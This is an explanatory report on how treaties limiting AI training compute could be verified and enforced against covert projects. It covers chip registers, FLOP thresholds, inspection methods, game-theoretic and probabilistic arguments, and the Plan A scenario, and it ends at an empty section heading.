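# The asymmetry of enforcement against covert AI development

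## Covert AI development and the rules proposed against it

Covert AI development is the training or improvement of AI systems in secret, in breach of an agreement or a law. No international agreement limits AI training today, so states do not yet have one to breach. Several groups have drafted such agreements, mostly because they fear that people would lose control of an artificial superintelligence, meaning an AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks. All of the drafts face doubts about whether their rules would hold against someone who set out to break them in secret. Skeptics commonly argue that enforcers are at a disadvantage because they must stop every violation, while a violator needs to succeed only once. Others reply that the violator has the harder job, because the work is long and conspicuous and must stay hidden at every step. A third camp thinks enforcement can work without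 being perfect. Who is right depends a good deal on what the rules forbid and how much a violator would have to hide.

### Why the rules fall on chips

To train an AI model, a developer runs data through it and adjusts its parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its behavior, until its output improves. For the most capable models, this takes thousands of specialized chips, usually packed together in large data centers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of its research on verification describes the amount of computing used in training as a useful though imperfect proxy for what a model can do. The institute holds that powerful AI built under present conditions would most likely kill everyone. Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial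 Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes limiting computing instead of capability itself, which would be the more natural thing to limit.

Chips are also a good target for inspection because they are physical objects from a few suppliers. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the advanced processors in them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) produce the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and that only ASML builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. The chips also use a lot of electricity. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100s draw roughly 10 megawatts around the clock.

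Most chips that run a finished model can also train a new one, so a government that wants to keep today's AI services cannot get rid of the hardware and has to check how it is used. Researchers also keep finding ways to train models with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of three each year, which is why they would also restrict research into training methods.

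### From chips to FLOP

The drafts measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses. A compute threshold is the amount of computing above which an agreement forbids, licenses or monitors AI work. To compare clusters built from different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, which Scher and colleagues put at 990 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format common in AI.

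A cluster of 16 such chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, performs 16 × 990 trillion, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁶, operations per second. If it runs without idling for a year (about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds), it delivers 5 × 10²³ FLOP.

Real clusters are idle some of the time, and Scher and colleagues assume that training uses half of a chip's peak speed. They also assume an 8-bit format in which the H100 works about twice as fast, so the two assumptions cancel out. On their figures, 16 H100s need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

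### The MIRI draft agreement

Those two numbers are the main thresholds in the full draft treaty, with commentary, that Scher and colleagues published for MIRI in November 2025. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people kept using existing models.

The draft prohibits training outright above 10²⁴ FLOP. The drafters set this ceiling below the existing frontier as a buffer against better training methods. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A separate ceiling of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training, the further training of a model after its initial run. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had publicly released the parameters of many of them. A treaty can forbid large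 modifications to the released models, though it cannot recall them.

Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers could train under supervision. They would have to report each run in advance, hand over the code, give inspectors supervised access to the data, and use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve in writing. The commentary, however, says this band requires reporting but not approval, so the draft is not quite consistent. Below 10²² FLOP, anyone could train freely.

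Enforcing a limit on FLOP depends on inspectors knowing where the chips are, so the draft requires states to register them. Any set of AI chips with a combined power of more than 16 H100-equivalents, either in one place or networked to work together, counts as a "covered chip cluster". The drafters say this threshold might later have to be lowered, for example to 8. Within 120 days of the agreement's start, each member state would have to find all such clusters on its territory, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of their locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. It would also have to update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips.

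The limit of 16 is a compromise. Very few individuals own that many, so hobbyists would not break the rule by accident, and anyone who stayed just under the limit would need about two years for a forbidden training run. A lower limit would be harder to police, and the drafters already expect this one to be challenging. They call many of their numbers best guesses that need further study.

### How the proposed limits compare

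Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for controlling AI hardware. Four specify numerical thresholds, while the others concentrate on verification methods. Besides the MIRI draft, those with thresholds are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre, all from 2025. The last two also limit how fast a computing system may run, in FLOP per second. The H100-equivalents in the table are based on the 16-bit speed given above.

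| Proposal | Training forbidden above | Training licensed or monitored above | Speed forbidden above | Speed licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | no limit given | 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | no limit given | no limit given | no limit given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100-equivalents) | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (about 100) |
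| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s (about 100,000) | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (about 1,000) |

The strict ceilings differ by a factor of a thousand, which changes what a violator has to hide. The next table shows how long clusters of various sizes would take to reach each ceiling. The calculation uses the effective speed that Scher and colleagues assume, with no loss of efficiency in larger clusters.

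| Hidden cluster (H100-equivalents) | FLOP in a year | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 × 10²³ | 2 years | 20 years | 2,000 years |
| 100 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 4 months | 3 years | 320 years |
| 1,000 | 3 × 10²⁵ | 12 days | 4 months | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 3 × 10²⁶ | 28 hours | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100,000 | 3 × 10²⁷ | 3 hours | 28 hours | 4 months |

Under the MIRI draft, a hidden cluster of 100 chips could produce a forbidden model in about three months. Under a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP, the same cluster could not realistically reach the limit, and inspectors would only need to look for sites with many thousands of chips. The higher ceiling is easier to police because it permits much more, including models trained with hundreds of times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3. If a dangerous system turned out to need only 10²⁵ FLOP, inspectors could enforce that ceiling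 perfectly and still fail to prevent one from being built. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would need. A lower ceiling leaves a larger margin of safety but increases the number of possible violators.

The speed limits control breakout time, the time a violator needs from the start of a violation to the forbidden result. A data center running at Miotti's speed limit would need 10⁸ seconds, a little over three years, to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. At Aguirre's limit it would need about four months. A state that abandoned the agreement and used its legal computers for illegal training would therefore give the others at least some time to react.

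### Three tasks for inspectors

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any computing powerful enough to break the agreement must be under control. They divide the work into three tasks, building on a grouping in the MIRI draft.

Inspectors must ensure that declared chips, whose location they know and whose use they can monitor, are used within the rules. The proposals would do this with resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and repeat runs of declared work to see whether the results match. Inspectors must also prevent new chips from being diverted by tracking each one from the factory to its installation in a monitored facility. Finally, they must find hidden capacity, meaning chips or data centers they do not know about.

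Koopmanschap and Barten judge that present methods suffice for declared chips and for new ones. They reason that an operator can cut the power to a declared facility if monitoring leaves doubts, and that governments can halt production at the few factories that matter if chip tracking fails. Both remedies are expensive. Hidden capacity has no such fallback, because a data center must be found before it can be switched off. Lower thresholds also make finding hidden capacity harder, and affect it more than the other two tasks. Satellites can pick out most sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if the owner doesn't try to hide them, but far fewer below that size. The eight proposals nevertheless deal mostly with declared chips.

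If the tracking of new chips works, inspectors would only need to search for hidden chips that existed when the agreement began. It is far from certain that tracking would work. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility, and they do not model how the United States and China would check that the other side's officials do their job. A government could cheat as chips leave the factory or inside a declared facility, as well as at a secret site.

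### Catching a violation and stopping it

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps the rules. Enforcement combines verification with the response to a violation, which may be prevention, punishment or forced stoppage. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection. Scher and colleagues also list responses, starting with diplomacy, economic sanctions and visa bans, followed by unspecified means to disrupt the offending project. One reason they give for concentrating chips in a few places is that other states can more easily monitor them and, in a crisis, strike them.

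The difficulty of enforcement depends on who is cheating. A private group inside a member state is probably the weakest opponent. Its government wants to find it, and can demand reports, search sales records, question the technicians who build data centers and send the police. MIRI says that domestic companies tend to be less adversarial than states and less willing to break the law.

A cheating signatory has declared most of its chips and admitted inspectors, which gives the other members a baseline to check against. But it also controls the police, customs service and official records that a domestic search relies on. Scher and colleagues concede that it is a significant challenge to give the other members justified confidence that a signatory is not running a secret project on undeclared chips. Under their draft, challenge inspections (short-notice inspections of a suspected site) need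 approval from an executive council, whose only initial members are the United States and China. The council's active decisions require consensus, so either country could apparently block an inspection of itself. The draft still allows both to use national technical means, a state's own monitoring tools such as satellites, which require no consent from the state observed.

A state outside the agreement has declared nothing and has no obligation to accept inspections. It may not try to hide its AI development, so detecting the work may be easier than stopping it. The coalition would rely first on denying the state chips and chip-making machines, and then on pressure or force.

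### Where things stood at the end of 2026

No agreement of this kind is in force or under negotiation between the two countries that would have to lead it. The idea of slowing down, once marginal, nevertheless now has support from some heads of AI companies. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called for slower capability gains in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). In late November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that developers would commit not to cross until they could better understand and monitor their models (Business Standard, *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the proposal. Pachocki would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, but he named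 no initial figure.

None of them is asking for a ban. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on November 30, sets out principles for legislation. These include independent safety tests with government power to block a model, and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before developers use a powerful new model to build its successor (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). Amodei called a full stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. Some members of Congress do want a ban. A bill introduced in September would permanently outlaw superintelligence and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). It would apply to companies in the United States but could not bind other countries.

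*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the two governments would meet by November for a dialogue on AI. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in a speech that the dialogue would include an exchange of practices for testing advanced models before release and a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). He did not mention limits on training, a register of chips or inspections.

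The summit in Shenzhen on November 19 did not change this. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that President Xi Jinping asked for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, while President Donald Trump said the United States opposes any "globalist" regulation of the technology. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centers abroad. Trump and Xi planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, with tariff cuts and the trade truce still to settle.

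## The argument that violators need to succeed only once

Skeptics often argue against limits on AI training with a line from the Irish Republican Army (IRA), a terrorist group that fought to end British rule in Northern Ireland. On October 12, 1984, the IRA bombed the Grand Hotel in Brighton during the Conservative Party's annual conference, killing five people. Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher was unhurt, but the blast badly damaged a bathroom she had left about two minutes earlier. In its statement claiming responsibility, quoted in Art Mac Eoin's *IRA bombs British Cabinet in Brighton*, the IRA said, "we only have to be lucky once- you will have to be lucky always".

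The IRA wrote this after failing to kill its main target, and it never did kill her. The police had come close to catching the bomber, Patrick Magee, a year earlier. He was planning to bomb a pub in Lancashire, but the man who drove him there was a police informer, and Magee fled to Dublin when he noticed the surveillance. The slogan leaves out failed attempts like that one.

People on the defending side adopted the argument anyway. Condoleezza Rice, President George W. Bush's national security adviser, said at the 9/11 Commission's *Ninth Public Hearing* (2004) that defenders "have to be right 100 percent of the time", while terrorists "only have to succeed once". She concluded that the United States had to go on the offensive against terrorists instead of waiting for them.

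Computer security specialists call the same idea the defender's dilemma. Google Cloud's *Using AI to reverse the "defender's dilemma"* says that attackers can choose among many targets, while defenders must protect all of them all the time. *The Defender's Dilemma* (Libicki, Ablon and Webb, 2015) studied the economics of the problem for the RAND Corporation. Its model projects that security tools lose 65% of their effectiveness over ten years if attackers develop countermeasures, as SecurityWeek reported. SecurityWeek repeated the line about luck but drew the milder lesson that defenders should make the lucky break too expensive to pursue.

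In *Why Information Security is Hard*, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson illustrated the argument with a hypothetical program that has a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. Paddy, who works for the IRA, tests for 1,000 hours a year and finds one bug. Brian, who defends the British Army's computers, has 10 million hours a year. Anderson credits Brian with finding 100,000 bugs, which gives him only a 10% chance of having found Paddy's. The rates Anderson states imply 10,000 bugs and a 1% chance, so Brian's position is even worse. Paddy can therefore get in even though Brian has 10,000 times as much testing time.

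Anderson also suggested ways to counter the attacker's advantage. One repair might remove many bugs at once, or designers could make the critical part of a system small enough to check completely. The narrow supply chain for AI chips similarly lets inspectors concentrate on a few factories. Paddy can also look for bugs at home for years without attracting attention, an advantage that a covert AI developer lacks.

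### The premises applied to AI

The argument that violators need to succeed only once has five premises when applied to AI. It assumes that many actors could break a limit on AI development, that each could try more than once, that nobody could undo a success, that anyone who held the finished model could copy it, and that inspectors could never prove that nothing was hidden.

Many companies and almost any government could afford the chips to break a ceiling as low as the MIRI draft's, while mainly states and the largest firms could afford to break one of 10²⁷ FLOP. Violators could also keep trying, since the agreement might have to last for decades. After a disappointing training run, a developer has lost time and electricity but still has the chips, the staff and whatever they learned.

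A successful violation is hard to contain because a trained model is a computer file that can be copied, whereas a state has to produce fresh nuclear material for every bomb. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), an analysis of coordination failures, lists the ease of copying models as one of the obstacles under "verification impossibility". If inspectors found and closed a secret data center, a copy might already be elsewhere. The copy would still need chips to run on, and MIRI expects that groups without large numbers of them could not run the best models at a competitive cost. The higher cost would matter less to a group that wanted to do damage than to one that wanted to sell a service.

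Knowledge of how to build a model can spread too. A commentary for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, observes that knowledge "cannot be uninvented". Its example is a June 2026 order from the US Commerce Department that forced Anthropic to take its strongest models offline. Anthropic pointed out that people could already reproduce the vulnerability behind the order in rival systems.

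*Why I think a global AI pause almost certainly won't happen* (2026) argues that covert AI development is harder to detect than nuclear testing. Even an underground nuclear explosion is nearly impossible to conceal, but a training run can look like ordinary data-center work, and improvements in algorithms leave no physical traces. The essay concludes that a pause is "meaningless" if nobody can detect defection.

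MIRI thinks an agreement could work, but it concedes much of this argument. In a post about cheating, a MIRI researcher guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring. If a single project controlled all of them, it could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about three years at the low end and in a little over three weeks at the high end. The chips would probably have many owners, so a single project would be unlikely to control them all, but even a small share would be enough to break the MIRI draft's ceiling. The post also cites early research which found that developers had created and tested about two-thirds of the training innovations studied with less computing power than 16 H100s provide. Chip controls alone would therefore not stop most of this work.

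### When one success is enough

Several of these premises hold for almost any prohibition. Drug traffickers and tax evaders are numerous, they try repeatedly, and no government can prove that it has caught them all, but the laws against them do not fail because one person gets away with it. A single violation makes a limit on AI fail only if one covert project could cause a catastrophe or gain decisive power, meaning enough that nobody could afterwards resist or punish it. If neither is true, other parties can still respond to a violation, and irreversibility and copying become much less serious problems.

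The argument that one success is enough applies only to a project that reaches superintelligence, or at least builds a system that can do comparable damage. Many violations would fall short of that. Because the MIRI draft's ceiling lies below the existing frontier, a secret run slightly above it would produce something the world already had.

Supporters of a treaty tend to accept that a single violation could be catastrophic. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the MIRI draft, Aaron Scher argues that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten people everywhere, so a treaty must cover the whole world. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a game-theoretic paper about a pause between the United States and China, instead considers the risk that a violator gains decisive power over the other country. It finds that an agreement between equally capable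 countries holds only if a secret breakout must open a lead of some minimum length, called the critical window, to be decisive. If even a very short lead were decisive, the other country would have no time to catch up or intervene.

### Signatories that cheat

MIRI's post on cheating responds to the common objection that China would sign an agreement, start a covert project and never be caught. This worry does not require a low opinion of China. *Agreements Have a Clock* finds that a pause can leave both countries better off, under its assumptions about what they value, but that each would still have an incentive to advance secretly.

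*Why I Think Pause is Impossible* explains the problem with the theory of repeated games. Rivals who deal with each other again and again can sustain cooperation, because a party that cheats today loses the benefits of cooperation later. Suppose a party earns *c* in each round of cooperation, *t* in the round when it cheats, and *p* in every round after the other side retaliates, with *t* greater than *c* and *c* greater than *p*. Suppose also that it values each round at a fraction δ of the one before. Cooperating forever is then worth *c*/(1 − δ), and cheating is worth *t* + δ*p*/(1 − δ). Cooperation pays as long as

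δ ≥ (*t* − *c*)/(*t* − *p*).

With payoffs of 3 for cooperation, 5 for cheating and 1 after retaliation, cooperation holds only if the discount factor δ is at least one half. The essay objects that a race to superintelligence does not go on indefinitely, because a winner with decisive power would collect the cheating payoff *t* and never face the later rounds. The calculation also assumes that the other side notices the cheating, and the essay denies that anyone could verify compliance.

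The size of *t* matters a great deal here, and it depends on what a government expects superintelligence to do. A government has an enormous temptation to cheat if it expects superintelligence to give it control of the world, and none if it expects superintelligence to kill everyone, including its own citizens. This is somewhat reassuring if most leaders come to share MIRI's fears, but the leader who goes ahead is likely to be the one who fears the technology least.

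In a discussion of *An international AI slowdown is ready whenever politicians*, a reader objected that security agencies would resist opening classified sites to foreign inspectors. Another participant replied that chip tracking could keep large numbers of chips out of such sites, and that other states could punish a refusal to admit inspectors. MIRI likewise answers that chip tracking and inspections would make a large secret project hard to hide.

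### Governments that cannot enforce the rules at home

A government might sign in good faith and then fail to control its own companies and officials. Miotti and colleagues would rely on national regulators with adequate independence from politics and the power to shut down training runs. Chinese regulators have little such independence, and the central government leaves much of the daily enforcement to local officials, whom it rewards for growth, investment and prestige.

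During China's 2013 to 2017 campaign against air pollution, local governments in Hebei and Shandong provinces protected their industries by under-reporting emissions, disabling monitoring equipment and delaying enforcement. They changed course only when the central government bypassed them by sending its own inspection teams. Local officials could protect a prized AI company in the same way, by delaying inspections or filtering what national regulators learn. Other countries would then struggle to tell whether Beijing had overlooked the company or was helping it.

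The comparison has limits, because Beijing might treat a threat to human survival more seriously than smog, and it has done better with civil nuclear power. Its nuclear regulators also work within ministries led by the Communist Party, but they cooperate with international inspectors and by most accounts do their job well. A treaty could therefore require competent regulators and outside supervision without requiring political independence. Even so, Beijing's signature alone would not guarantee that Chinese companies complied.

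### States and groups outside an agreement

In a post on states that refuse to join, MIRI writes that "it only takes one" reckless project outside the agreement to cancel out the restraint of all its members. MIRI also accepts that partial membership could make matters worse, because cautious developers would slow down while careless ones continued. Outsiders could also help members cheat. A signatory might secretly move its research to an unmonitored country, and a few skilled researchers emigrating could greatly strengthen a foreign project.

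Under MIRI's proposal, the coalition would offer holdouts access to its computing clusters if they joined, and would ban imports of their AI services if they did not. Members would make it illegal for their citizens to fund, teach or assist forbidden research anywhere. A state that wanted to withdraw would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralize its chip clusters, so that it could not leave and start training.

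MIRI cites the treatment of North Korea and Iran over their nuclear programs as precedents. North Korea is an awkward example because it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons, and the sanctions that followed have not made it give them up. The world has lived with that failure for two decades, but it could not survive an equivalent failure with AI if MIRI is right about superintelligence.

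Private groups could also try to develop AI covertly. A reader of MIRI's post on cheating gave the example of Latin American drug cartels, which have a lot of money, an interest in unconventional weapons and a record of surviving police campaigns. They might also attract researchers whose work had become illegal. The MIRI researcher replied that this was a non-trivial problem, but that few people know how to build frontier models and most of them would face strong social pressure not to work for a cartel.

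### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Even if every one of these actors has only a small chance, the chances add up. Let *s* be the probability that a single attempt succeeds. It then fails with probability 1 − *s*. If *n* attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not affect the others, the probability that all of them fail is (1 − *s*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The probability of at least one success is therefore

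1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ.

If 20 actors each have a 2% chance of success every year for ten years, they make 200 attempts, and the probability of at least one success is about 98% (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰). With 5 actors and a yearly chance of 1%, there are 50 attempts over the same period, and the probability is about 39%.

| Actors, each trying every year for ten years | 0.1% yearly chance | 1% yearly chance | 2% yearly chance |
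|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 18% |
| 5 | 5% | 39% | 64% |
| 20 | 18% | 87% | 98% |

To keep the ten-year risk below 5%, enforcers would have to hold each of the 20 actors to a yearly chance of success of about 1 in 3,900. With 5 actors, the limit would be about 1 in 1,000. This is the best version of the skeptics' case because it does not require any violator to be especially capable or any inspector to be incompetent. But all of the inputs are made up. Nobody has a record of covert superintelligence projects from which to estimate *s*, and the formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed.

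### What the formula leaves out

Attempts to build the same technology under the same inspection system are not independent. If a large project turns out to be impossible to hide, it will be impossible for nearly everyone, and if inspectors have a blind spot, several violators may benefit from it. Suppose there is an even chance that *s* is zero for all actors or 4% for all of them. The average is still 2%, but the probability of at least one success in 200 attempts drops from 98% to 50%. Uncertainty shared by all attempts always lowers this probability if the average stays the same. However, the average could change as violators learn from failed projects and inspectors learn from the ones they catch.

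Violators who are caught may also lose their later chances. If each project has a 2% chance of success in any year and a 20% chance that inspectors find it and stop it for good, its chance of success over ten years is about 8%, compared with 18% if nobody stops it. With 20 such projects, the chance that at least one succeeds is still 82%. So catching a fifth of the active violators each year would help, but not nearly enough if there were 20 determined projects.

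There may be far fewer attempts, because the number depends on what actors expect to happen to them. MIRI's proposed penalties escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and the seizure or destruction of hardware, and a government that took them seriously might never start. If such threats reduced the number of actors from 20 to 5, the risk at a yearly chance of 2% would fall from 98% to 64%. Deterrence can also break down suddenly. MIRI notes that a state might race for superintelligence if it thought it could finish before others stopped it. Rivals who discovered the project and doubted they could stop it might then abandon the agreement and join the race, turning one attempt into several.

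Most covert projects would probably fail even if nobody were looking for them. They need chips, electricity, money and people who know how to train a frontier model. MIRI thinks that if the United States, China and their close allies controlled the supply chain, no outside country could produce state-of-the-art AI hardware, and the chips outsiders already owned would gradually wear out. It also thinks the researchers critical to frontier development probably number in the hundreds. A cartel or a small state might exceed a low compute threshold and still be far from building a superintelligence, although the gap would narrow as training came to need less compute.

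The 20 actors in the example therefore have very unequal chances of success. If two of them each have a 2% chance per year and the other 18 each have a 0.01% chance, the probability of at least one success in ten years is about 34%, and the two strong actors account for almost all of it. The weaker actors add much less to the danger than the formula seems to suggest. A one-in-three risk would still be intolerable if success meant extinction, but most of it would come from a couple of capable states, whose chips, researchers and data centers foreign intelligence services would already be watching.

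## The argument that violators must stay hidden at every step

A hacker who has broken into a company's network still has to find the valuable files and copy them out without anyone noticing. The computer security specialist Richard Bejtlich (2009), in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, called this the intruder's dilemma. Although an intruder needs to get into only one machine, a defender can start responding after spotting just one sign of the intrusion. Someone is more likely to notice as the intruder spreads further.

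People who think a limit on AI development could work argue that a violator would have to avoid detection at every stage. A covert project has to obtain chips, find a site and enough electricity, recruit experts and then run for months. If anyone notices it at any of these stages, other countries can try to stop it.

The argument works best for large projects. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the leading systems had more than 100,000 chips, cost billions of dollars and used as much power as a medium-sized city. A cluster of 100 chips, enough to exceed the MIRI draft's ceiling, would draw only about 100 kilowatts, and far fewer people would be in a position to notice it.

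### The stages of a covert project

Suppliers are in the best position to notice when chips are diverted. Inspectors could compare the sales records of Nvidia and TSMC with the chips that each country declares. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) adds that customs officers could look for imports well beyond what a region's declared data centers need, and that banks could flag unusually large purchases. It cites a case from the early 2010s in which one bank's report of suspicious activity uncovered an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of more than $100 million. However, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 despite existing controls.

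The chips then need a building with strong cooling and a large power supply. Construction firms, the local utility and the neighbors would all see part of this, and foreign satellites might too. An analyst who knew how much electricity a site used could estimate how much computing it did, although Wasil and colleagues caution that rough measurements may reveal only large violations. Outsiders also miss many computing sites that nobody is trying very hard to hide. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* compiled more than 500 systems from public data and estimated that these were only 10% to 20% of what existed. Intelligence services and utilities have better information, but they would still need a reason to look at a particular site.

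Relatively few people know how to build a frontier model. MIRI puts the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000. Its post on cheating gives what it calls an uncertain gut estimate that if the best 500 researchers stopped working on frontier AI, progress in algorithms would fall to perhaps 33% of its current rate. An intelligence service could keep track of 500 known people. But the same estimate implies that everyone else could keep a third of the progress going. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and a government with several years could train more experts.

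The data center then has to run for months, and anyone who works there could inform on it. Contractors and local residents may also know enough to raise suspicions. Foreign intelligence services can recruit these people or intercept their messages. Chips also wear out, and a project that has to replace them must take the risks of buying them again. MIRI knows of no good estimate of how long chips last.

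### Where the comparison with hacking breaks down

Bejtlich conceded that security teams often can't see enough to detect an intruder, because other departments own the computers, even though a company can put monitoring software on every machine it owns. This problem is much worse for foreign inspectors, since a cheating government controls nearly everything they would want to examine.

A security team can also act on a single suspicious sign, because disconnecting a machine over a false alarm wastes only an afternoon of someone's work. A government that imposes sanctions or bombs a data center over a false alarm has made a far more serious mistake, so it will usually want more evidence first. The violator can keep working while the government gathers that evidence.

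The AI developer would find it harder to recover from a loss than the hacker, who can lose access to one company and try another the next day. A developer that loses a large data center may have lost billions of dollars' worth of chips, with little prospect of replacing them if inspectors control the chip factories.

### MIRI's case that signatories could not easily cheat

MIRI argues that a serious project needs both chips and researchers, and that inspectors can watch both. It expects inspectors to find the vast majority of existing chips and practically all new ones. At the factories, they could install cameras, count components at each stage of production and check that defective parts were discarded.

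To watch the researchers, MIRI would place auditors inside the organizations that used to do frontier research. For example, if OpenAI stopped building new models and only sold products based on existing ones, the United States and China would each want enough access to confirm it. The post compares this to American nuclear power plants, each of which must have two resident inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A much milder version is already under development. A staff member at METR, which evaluates frontier models, writes in *Total research transparency would be nice* that METR's job is to prototype third-party auditing of AI companies, and supports more assessments from inside them.

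Auditors can watch only the organizations that admit them. They might notice a company's best researchers leaving for jobs that nobody would explain, but inspectors would need a whistleblower to learn what those people did next. Wasil and colleagues suggest offering whistleblowers rewards, legal protection and secure ways to report. They point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which paid $83 million to three people who exposed the misuse of customer funds at Merrill Lynch. A government running a secret AI project could prevent its staff from contacting inspectors. Wasil and colleagues would therefore also have inspectors meet employees regularly in person, which helps only if the inspectors know who the employees are.

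The MIRI draft's list of approved training techniques would give inspectors another way to detect violations. An unlisted method in a large training run on declared chips would be evidence of forbidden research, so a covert project would have to use its hidden chips to test new ideas at scale.

Restricting research is still the weakest part of this plan, as MIRI admits. MIRI has not precisely defined the research it wants to restrict or settled on a way to verify that it has stopped. Many useful experiments need few chips, so controlling hardware would not prevent them. Verification would also become harder if AI systems could do the research themselves, because there would be fewer people to watch. MIRI gives this as one of its main reasons for wanting an agreement soon.

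MIRI also assumes that world leaders share at least some of its fear of superintelligence. It argues that frightened governments would accept invasive inspections and spend billions of dollars on better ones if existing methods fell short. That is plausible, but governments that were only mildly worried might sign a treaty with much weaker inspections, and MIRI's optimism would not apply to that treaty.

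### The estimates in Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, has tried to quantify a covert Chinese project. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the group published a scenario called Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Its *AI 2040* announcement describes the plan as "a recommendation, not a prediction". Unlike the MIRI draft, the plan lets both countries keep improving AI, at an agreed pace and in data centers that each side can audit.

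*Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains how the two countries would find each other's chips. Most are in giant data centers that would be hard to hide, and sales records would lead inspectors to most of the others. The group estimates that the countries could find 98.5% of existing chips. If China put the other 1.5% into a secret military project, it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview with the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, report that about 99% of AI computing is in large data centers that governments could declare.

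The remaining 1% or so could still be a lot of chips. Readers discussing *Additional research for Plan A* quoted the group's estimate that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The group is 80% confident in this range, assuming that China starts a year before the deal and that both sides are competent. Its median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents. This is three times MIRI's highest guess, but Plan A begins in 2029, when the world would have many more chips. At the speeds assumed earlier, that many chips could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about eight days.

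Plan A therefore relies on violators falling too far behind to win, rather than on keeping them below a compute ceiling. In the discussion of *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, one of the plan's authors wrote that a covert project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal. It would also struggle to use the best legal AI systems for its research, because monitors would probably notice. The author gave such a project about a 10% chance of building AI better than top human experts by 2040 without being detected. The deal itself had about a 50% chance of collapsing or seriously weakening by then, in the author's estimate, which makes covert projects look like the smaller problem.

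A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog quoted a similar passage from the scenario, which puts China's chance of victory through a covert project below 10% and concludes that the project "would not be worth taking in the first place". The reader objected that China might sign the deal mainly to slow America down, while running a covert project on the side. This undermines the claim that China would have no reason to start such a project, though it doesn't make the project more likely to win.

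The 10% figure covers both staying hidden and making fast enough progress, so it is not an estimate of how often inspectors would miss a project. It also depends on frontier AI continuing to need a lot of computing. If someone found a method that needed far less, 1.5 million chips might be more than enough. The author replied that such discoveries have been rare, which is reassuring but not conclusive. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it still has "substantial uncertainty".

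### One project and ten projects

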